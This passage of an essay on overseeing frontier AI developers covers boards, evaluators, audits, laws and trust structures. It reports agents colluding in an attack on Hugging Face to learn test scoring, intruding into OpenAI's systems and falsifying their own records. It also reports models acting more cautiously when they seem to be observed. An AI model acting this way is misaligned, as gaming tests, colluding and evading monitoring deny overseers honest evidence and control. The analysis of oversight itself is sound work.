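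An anonymous channel reduces that risk. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI created a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, because they don't answer to management. But in a small team, a manager may be able to guess who wrote a technical complaint. Directors also can't easily ask an anonymous whistleblower follow-up questions about a biology result.

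### Advisers and researchers who work for the board

Directors can also hire their own advisers. When OpenAI formed the SSC in 2024, it said it would consult outside experts to support the committee, including Rob Joyce and John Carlin, two former cybersecurity officials. Joyce was already advising the company on security, so he might have been assessing his own advice on some questions. A committee gets a more independent opinion if it chooses and pays the adviser and receives the report before management does.

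The SSC may not have the staff to use such advice well. Its members are part-time. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. OpenAI agreed in the restructuring to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Even two or three full-time researchers could read complete test results, repeat part of a disputed test, and tell the committee which questions to ask. They would need guaranteed access to models and records so that management could not limit what they see.

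Critics of Anthropic's LTBT made a similar proposal in 2025. Under the safety policy then in force, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, but the company wrote those reports. The critics suggested that a member of Anthropic's alignment science team should also report to the trust regularly. Ideally the trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic couldn't dismiss them. The person would hold no shares in the company, and their identity would be public.

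This would give the trustees someone who understands the work and has much less to lose by being frank. But one researcher can't follow every team, and colleagues might become guarded around someone whose job is to report on them. The researcher might also gradually come to share the views of Anthropic's staff after working with them every day. A fixed term would limit that, but it would mean replacing the researcher just as they had learned where to look for problems.

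None of these sources of information would stop staff from rebelling against a board's decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. The same critics therefore suggested that Amodei tell employees in advance that he would not campaign against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that staff shouldn't undermine them either. He could break that promise, but employees would remember it, so a board that had to act against him would have a better chance of keeping their support than OpenAI's directors had.

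## What can auditors, evaluators and governments check or stop?

An outside body can give directors and the public evidence about a model without going through management. In 2026 such bodies gained much more access to frontier developers, mostly because the developers chose to grant it. No published agreement allows an outside evaluator to stop a release. Governments sometimes can, but the new American state laws rely mainly on disclosure requirements and fines.

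### Testing, auditing and compelling

An evaluator tests the model. To settle the dispute over the biology test, it would need time with the model, preferably including a version without the usual filters, and full details of the earlier tests. The evaluator could report an alarming result to the company and, if its contract allowed, to the public, but it couldn't postpone the launch.

An auditor checks the company's controls instead, such as whether both groups' findings reached the directors unaltered. It needs documents, records of who approved what, and private interviews with staff. An auditor can refuse to confirm that the controls work, but this delays a launch only if someone with authority has made the launch depend on a favorable audit.

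Depending on the law, a regulator can force a company to hand over documents, fine it or order a model off the market. But it still needs people who can interpret the evidence it gets, such as a biology result.

Some government bodies can test models but not block them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines models that developers agree to share. On September 28, 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute published its findings about the model's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. OpenAI's customers didn't know the results until then, though OpenAI may have.

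The US government also relies on developers' consent. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). When officials were about to brief companies on the scheme in August, the White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the rules. If outsiders don't know what a review covers, they can't judge how much assurance it provides.

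### The White House accord, layer by layer

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Its four "layers of controls and audits" resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's wording.

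The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". They have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways. Because these controls cover training, they apply earlier than a rule about releases would. But the companies promised to monitor without agreeing on any result that would oblige them to stop.

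For the second layer, each company sets up an internal team to make sure the controls work and someone fixes any problems. The accord doesn't require this team to be independent of management. The team's two duties can also conflict, because a team that helps repair a control will later check its own repair.

The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company can choose either. The outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could pass with a weak control. In the launch example, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had run its biology test as planned, even if the test was too easy to reveal anything.

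The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord gives this committee no explicit power to halt a release while it waits for a fix. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has that power, so the accord adds little at OpenAI. The accord could matter more at a company whose board has no such committee.

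### What the accord leaves open

The National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, what they must report, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could therefore keep a thorough audit secret or publicize a superficial one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to review its safety controls within a narrow scope and receives a favourable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, it has a reason to approve of them. If the main risks fell outside the scope, customers may think the report covers more than it does. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, and to state in each report what they left out. Her objections are good, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a commercial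 interest in stricter rules about who may perform them.

The accord contains no penalties, but the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that breaks a public promise. Cato likes the accord's flexibility but worries that nobody has set limits on the government. A company can't know which agency would decide whether its controls were "robust", or whether a good audit would protect it from a lawsuit.

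Companies that didn't sign the accord have made no commitments under it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A new developer could also ignore the accord.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually settle some of these questions. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development.

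By December the signatories had at least accepted deadlines, which the White House announced after a meeting on December 3 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

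Outsiders can now see whether a company has missed a deadline. But the company sets the standards its auditor is supposed to check against, and the auditor may start a month before those standards are ready.

### What binding laws add

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on the largest developers. Lawfare puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in most cases in California and within 72 hours in New York.

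Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. If none were, the company can still release the model as long as it discloses that. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine does.

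Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires the companies it covers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether bad news reaches the board. It is less useful for decisions about particular models, because a developer may release several between audits. An auditor might not discover the mishandled biology test until months after the launch.

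In California, a 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and another, SB 813, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers. In October 2026 the state enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation can keep out unqualified firms, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, because a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

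The European Union's code of practice divides responsibility for systemic risk within a company among those who oversee the risk, those who manage it, those who support and monitor that work, and those who provide assurance. It also requires companies that sign to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two main exceptions: when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

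The second exception makes sense when experts are scarce, since a test by unqualified people could be worse than none. But it means that the newest kinds of risk are the most likely to go without outside review, because the fewest people know how to test for them. When this happens, the code requires companies to account for the extra uncertainty.

The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, gives the European Commission the strongest formal power among these laws. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

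In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models by qualified third parties before release, The Decoder reports. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, a government agency similar to the US aviation regulator could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes third-party evaluation and stronger corporate governance.

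The federal government can already stop some models without such a law. The Cato Institute describes the use of export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a de facto market ban, and fears that officials could use this kind of power arbitrarily. A regulator required to publish its reasons and rely on test evidence would be easier to challenge when it was wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

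The most detailed public example of outside review followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave access to two METR employees and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a METR contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

The reviewers originally had two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers asked how OpenAI had put the data together and noted in their drafts that they were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days on site in total. On the last visit it shared 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler rule that picked up agents using the main message board. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with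 nine of OpenAI's researchers.

A review based only on the first set could have given a distorted picture, since that set contained the agents OpenAI already suspected. The reviewers had no power to demand more data, but they could publish a report that called the evidence incomplete. OpenAI may have provided the data to avoid such a report, or simply because it wanted a better investigation.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' test would be scored. Some agents identified the attack as outside their task but took part anyway. These findings gave other developers a reason to monitor groups of agents as well as single ones.

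OpenAI decided what the reviewers could investigate. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation, and its planned repairs. The reviewers therefore couldn't judge why staff had let testing continue after warning signs, or whether OpenAI's response would prevent another attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the developer's countermeasures, which could take weeks or months.

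OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers secured a statement at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One noted gap concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI withheld this information as intellectual property, though it could help explain why the model behaved as it did.

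METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It still wasn't fully independent. The reviewers acknowledged that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their frankness is a good sign, but a reviewer with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to weigh what it published against outsiders' future access.

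Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the three reviewers could not read them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The reviewers saw no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The agents under investigation had also experimented with falsifying their own records.

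The work would have been impossible in the available time without AI help. That supports the objection that auditing methods lag behind the models, though the objection also applies to the company's own staff. The reviewers could at least have checked more of the work by hand with more time and people.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside analysis (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now required monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also isolating risky work more strictly and writing clearer rules on when to report a concern, who could stop a run, and who could approve restarting it.

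These changes address real weaknesses, but outsiders can't attribute them to the review. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation, but the company had started many of the changes while that investigation was still going on. The changes were also outside METR's scope, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they were adequate.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Evaluators who visit only after an incident can't prevent it. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies permanently, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

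Anthropic had this partly in place by October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public.

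Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal, because if Anthropic were considering a design that produced fewer readable reasoning steps, METR might be unable to examine the feature that made the model harder to monitor.

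Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see the secret material and give the public a reasoned conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so it matters how Anthropic selects its evaluators and what it lets them do.

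Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If the biology test in the launch example were Anthropic's, the outsiders best qualified to criticise it would need the company's permission to do so publicly. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this review.

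Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

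Anthropic's criteria include financial and operational independence. Accenture arguably meets them, since a firm that large probably wouldn't collapse if it lost Anthropic as a client. But the people running its joint business with Anthropic would still lose revenue if a harsh report damaged the relationship.

Nonprofits that raise their own money avoid this problem but may be too small for the job. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" If an independent body collected a levy from developers and distributed it, the industry would pay, but individual companies would not choose who received their money. No developer has announced an arrangement that works this way.

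On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires less, so OpenAI could plausibly fulfill it while breaking the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to deeper access.

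### Can embedded evaluators stay independent and keep up?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors primarily need access to people and that documents alone are nearly useless to them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says an auditor can't get anything done with either a million documents or none.

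This is an argument for placing evaluators inside the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. A developer can weaken an evaluator even while granting all its requests for data if employees are afraid to speak, as Korbak said his former colleagues at OpenAI were after the three dismissals.

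Chiodo recommends this closeness but also warns that an evaluator who has a desk and goes to the Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Anthropic compares it to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Those inspectors also spend years among bankers, but they work for an authority that can demand records and give orders, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

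Audit teams also lack skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly check that part of the work. Six people can't come close to this at a large developer, but they can look closely at the decisions that matter most, as long as they, rather than the company, choose which ones to examine.

More staff wouldn't stop models from behaving differently depending on who seems to be using them. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported tests that gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour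 harder for testers to detect.

An embedded evaluator who uses a company laptop and internal tools may look like an employee to the model. The test could then make the model seem more careful than it is with the public. Chiodo suggests observing models when they don't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help people anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. He says the field doesn't really know how to solve this. An evaluator can both run tests and sample ordinary use, but a clean result from either should carry less weight than a bad one.

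### Binding decisions and Meta's Oversight Board

A company can still launch after any of these evaluators reports a danger. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos think an outside body should be able to make decisions that bind the company. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend funding that the company can't take back and fixed terms for members, whom the company could remove only for misconduct or a similar cause. The body would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly even to advice it was free to reject.

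The proposal addresses the objection that the client pays the auditor. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more when the money runs low, so the Board still partly depends on Meta.

The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether particular posts should stay up on Meta's platforms, and more than 300 broader, non-binding recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. That is a respectable share if the count is fair, but "partly" can include very limited adoption, and Meta may favor the least burdensome recommendations.

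In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could still rule on individual posts, but it had no power over the policy change, which affected far more posts. An AI overseer that could block one model but couldn't stop the developer from rewriting its safety framework would be similarly limited.

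Meta also loses very little when it restores a post. A developer that had to hold back a model for six weeks could lose customers and revenue, so it might comply much less reliably than Meta does. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that their Board is far from perfect and that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but they maintain that the underlying problem, private companies with great power over the public, is the same.

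The Board has usually ruled after Meta acted, and its rulings have often taken weeks or months. To act before a launch ten days away, a similar body would need to see the disputed biology result almost as soon as the testers did and have experts who could interpret it. It would also have to know that the result existed. In 2021 the Board found that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, its system for giving prominent users special treatment. Facebook hadn't mentioned the system when it referred the suspension of Donald Trump's account to the Board, and disclosed it only after the Board asked.

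## Who can hold each overseer to account?

An overseer can miss a danger or hold back a harmless model for months. Someone therefore needs the power to demand an explanation and to replace an overseer who keeps making such mistakes, though whoever holds that power can also use it against an overseer who was right.

The table compares four kinds of overseer. "Mission trustees" are people who guard a company's public purpose. At Anthropic they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and at OpenAI the directors of the OpenAI Foundation.

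| | Safety staff | Company directors | Mission trustees | Outside auditors and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Management | OpenAI: the Foundation. Anthropic: the LTBT (four) and shareholders (three) | Sitting members choose new ones | Usually the developer |
| Who can remove them? | Management | Those who appointed them | OpenAI: fellow Foundation directors. Anthropic: a large majority of stockholders can end the trust | The developer, by ending the contract or the access |
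| Who pays them? | The developer, often partly in shares | The company | Unclear; Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in it | The developer, or donors in the case of some nonprofits |
| What must they publish? | Nothing themselves; the company publishes its safety framework | Financial filings if the company is listed; a report to shareholders on the public benefit every two years | OpenAI: the Foundation's annual tax return. Anthropic: no known duty | Whatever the contract or the law requires |
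| Who can sue them? | The company; shareholders too, if the employee is a corporate officer | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | OpenAI: state attorneys general. Anthropic: the company and some long-standing stockholders | The client; other people only in limited cases |

Safety staff answer to management in almost every respect. Senior staff may also have a legal duty, because a Delaware court held in 2023 that a company's officers must watch for serious problems in their own area. A head of safety who ignored repeated warnings could therefore face a lawsuit, but an ordinary tester probably couldn't.

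Outside evaluators may lose access after a harsh report, but they have less to fear from being lenient. If they wrongly approve a dangerous model, the people it harms will usually struggle to sue them, since courts are reluctant to let people sue an auditor that someone else hired. The evaluator's reputation would suffer, though perhaps years later.

Directors have the most developed legal duties of the four, but who chooses them also matters, and at Anthropic management has some say. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*.

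### Directors' duties and the Caremark test

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Their directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company instead of for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Courts rarely second-guess a decision that meets both duties, even if it turns out badly. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from damages for carelessness, so shareholders who want money from them have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

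Under a test that grew out of a 1996 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, directors who fail to notice wrongdoing are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. The case involved Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients. An occasional lapse isn't enough for liability, because the court required "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, as quoted in a legal commentary on Mondaq.

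*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a rare case in which shareholders suing a company's directors survived a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had food safety procedures and government inspectors visited its factories, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. A similar claim against Boeing's directors survived a motion to dismiss in 2021.

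An AI developer's board could fail in the same way. Shareholders might have a claim if the board had no procedure for hearing about dangerous test results and so never learned of the disputed biology test, or if directors read repeated reports of models escaping their test environments and did nothing. Directors who heard from both groups of testers and then approved the launch would almost certainly be safe from such a claim, even if the model later helped someone make a weapon. The legal test therefore gives boards a reason to find out about risks but very little reason to decide well what to do about them.

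Plaintiffs seldom win, partly because they must describe in some detail what the directors did before they can question anyone under oath, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders usually have to show that the board couldn't judge fairly whether to bring it. Almost any working reporting system defeats the first kind of claim, and the second requires proof of what directors actually knew. Any damages go to the company, so a member of the public injured by its model would have to sue the company itself, under other laws.

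Courts have also applied the test mainly to companies that broke the law, and much less readily to those that took lawful risks that turned out badly. California's SB 53 may therefore matter more here than its small fines suggest, because it makes violating a safety framework illegal. A board that never checks whether the company follows its framework then looks more like Blue Bell's.

### What public benefit status changes

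The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance profit against its public purpose, but Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither the statute nor the courts have explained how to do so when the two conflict. A director can therefore cite the public purpose to defend delaying a profitable model, or the shareholders to defend launching it.

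The public can't enforce the balance, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. For an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. A listing therefore lets many more investors sue, but investors are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

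Investors who sued would probably lose anyway. The law protects directors whose balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not irrational. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, so they can hardly say it misled them.

Public benefit status lets directors put safety first but makes it hard to punish them if they don't. Anthropic acknowledged this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it explained why it had created the trust and wrote that the corporate form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

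### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

OpenAI faces an additional check because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. State attorneys general can go to court if a charity's directors abandon its purpose. Delaware's attorney general has authority over the foundation because it is incorporated there, and California's has authority because it operates there.

The attorneys general showed that they can influence a developer without going to trial. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control of the commercial company. By May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it had dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, as Fried and Reiter recount. The restructuring that followed preserved that control and led to California's memorandum on the safety committee.

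Elon Musk, an early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He claimed that his $38 million in seed money came with conditions, including that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that the money came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the claim to go to trial and rejected an argument that Musk could not sue because he had donated through an intermediary, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

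According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk sued to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to break up the for-profit company, and the defendants could have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

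The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, it also left open whether donors to nonprofit AI companies may challenge a conversion to for-profit status. The January ruling helps future donors a little, but it is only a trial judge's preliminary decision about one donor.

For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with proven power over OpenAI's mission. But they are elected politicians with many other cases. Both sides can agree to end California's memorandum, so a future attorney general who cared less about AI safety could give up what the current one obtained.

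Anthropic's trust has no public official in a comparable role. According to a 2023 account by the law professor John Morley and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the public would have to rely on the company or those stockholders to act.

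### Guardians who override investors

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, think OpenAI and Anthropic have built conflict into their structures. Each company raises billions of dollars from investors who want profits, then lets a self-appointed group decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter call the members of these groups "agents without principals". Ordinary directors answer to shareholders, but these members claim to represent society, which has no power to dismiss them.

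Pay can't solve the problem because, although a company can reward directors for a higher share price, nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Guardians therefore have no incentive that ties them to either investors or the mission. They may do too little for the mission, or do something drastic that harms both it and investors.

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with such an arrangement. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Their decision harmed Unilever. Several US states sold its securities, and the dispute ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever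 permanently gave the licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

The paper treats the dismissal of Sam Altman as the second such failure. OpenAI's directors put investors' money at risk, then lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. During the crisis, one director said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Perhaps that is true in an extreme case, but employees and investors were never going to accept it from a board that hadn't explained the dismissal.

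Two failures are a small sample, as the paper acknowledges, and the second fits the theory less well than the first. WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. The researchers who left later may have had other reasons too. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Still, Fried and Reiter identify a real gap. The usual worry is that mission guardians will give in to investors, but they could also refuse to give in and be wrong. Under OpenAI's structure, investors have no way to remove them.

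### Guardians who are too weak

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and see it as sensible protection for investors, but others take it as a reason to doubt that the trust has much power at all.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. A later version of the post called the trust's growing number of board appointments encouraging but still raised concerns about investors' power over it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* instead interprets the company's charter to mean that Anthropic can't take away the trust's powers while the trust holds its special shares, which only the trust can choose to convert,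 though it admits that this "seems crazy".

These readings are compatible if the charter stops the company from weakening the trust but a separate rule lets stockholders do so. Those stockholders might be the founders and employees. Drawing on the 2026 listing documents, Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the two groups together can overrule the trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters, and the founders vote through a single share, on which each continuing founder has one vote.

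If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can override the trustees include those whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check. This makes the trustees less independent than they would be if outside investors held that power. It also makes a repeat of November 2023 less likely, since the trustees would know beforehand that they couldn't win a dispute with the founders and staff together.

The trust has some power. It has appointed directors, and the founders would have to override it publicly, which would do some harm to a company that advertises the trust's independence. But there is no public example of the trust imposing something the founders opposed.

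Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard Law School, doubts such structures more generally. He wrote in 2023 that even creative ones "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because developers need so much outside investment. In his view, an internal safety team will not last unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

Both criticisms can be true of the same guardian if its only power is too drastic for everyday use. Suppose trustees can replace directors but can't delay a model. They let ten doubtful launches pass because none seems serious enough to justify replacing directors. Before the eleventh, they replace half the board, the staff revolt, and investors lose billions. The trustees did too little about the first ten launches and then overreacted to the eleventh. Ben & Jerry's had a similar history, with two decades of private compromise followed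 by a public fight that the directors lost.

A smaller power, such as the OpenAI safety committee's right to hold back a single model, would help with both problems. If the committee is wrong to hold a model back, the company loses some weeks of sales and can then release it.

### Making overseers harder to dismiss

Safety staff have the opposite problem to OpenAI's mission guardians, because their own managers can dismiss them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes borrowing protections from parts of the US government. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. The bank also earns its own income, so Congress can't withhold its funding.

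At OpenAI, the idea would protect members of the Safety Advisory Group and the testing team from dismissal, and require the board to ratify their appointments. The company would also fund their work from a reserve that didn't depend on its growth. The chief executive could still reject their advice, but couldn't replace them to get more convenient advice.

Caputo acknowledges that this would slow decisions down. Protecting overseers from dismissal also makes bad ones harder to correct. The usual legal grounds for dismissing a protected official are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. On a narrow reading, none of these covers a safety chief who works hard and follows every rule but misjudges one model after another. The chief's errors, whether too strict or too lenient, would then continue until the term of office ended.

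For-cause protection also invites disputes over what counts as a cause. OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, which would be a good cause if true. The rule might not have saved their jobs, but it could still have helped if the board, rather than management, had to examine the evidence first. A company could limit the drawbacks of protection by combining it with a single fixed term and an outside review of the overseer's past judgements.

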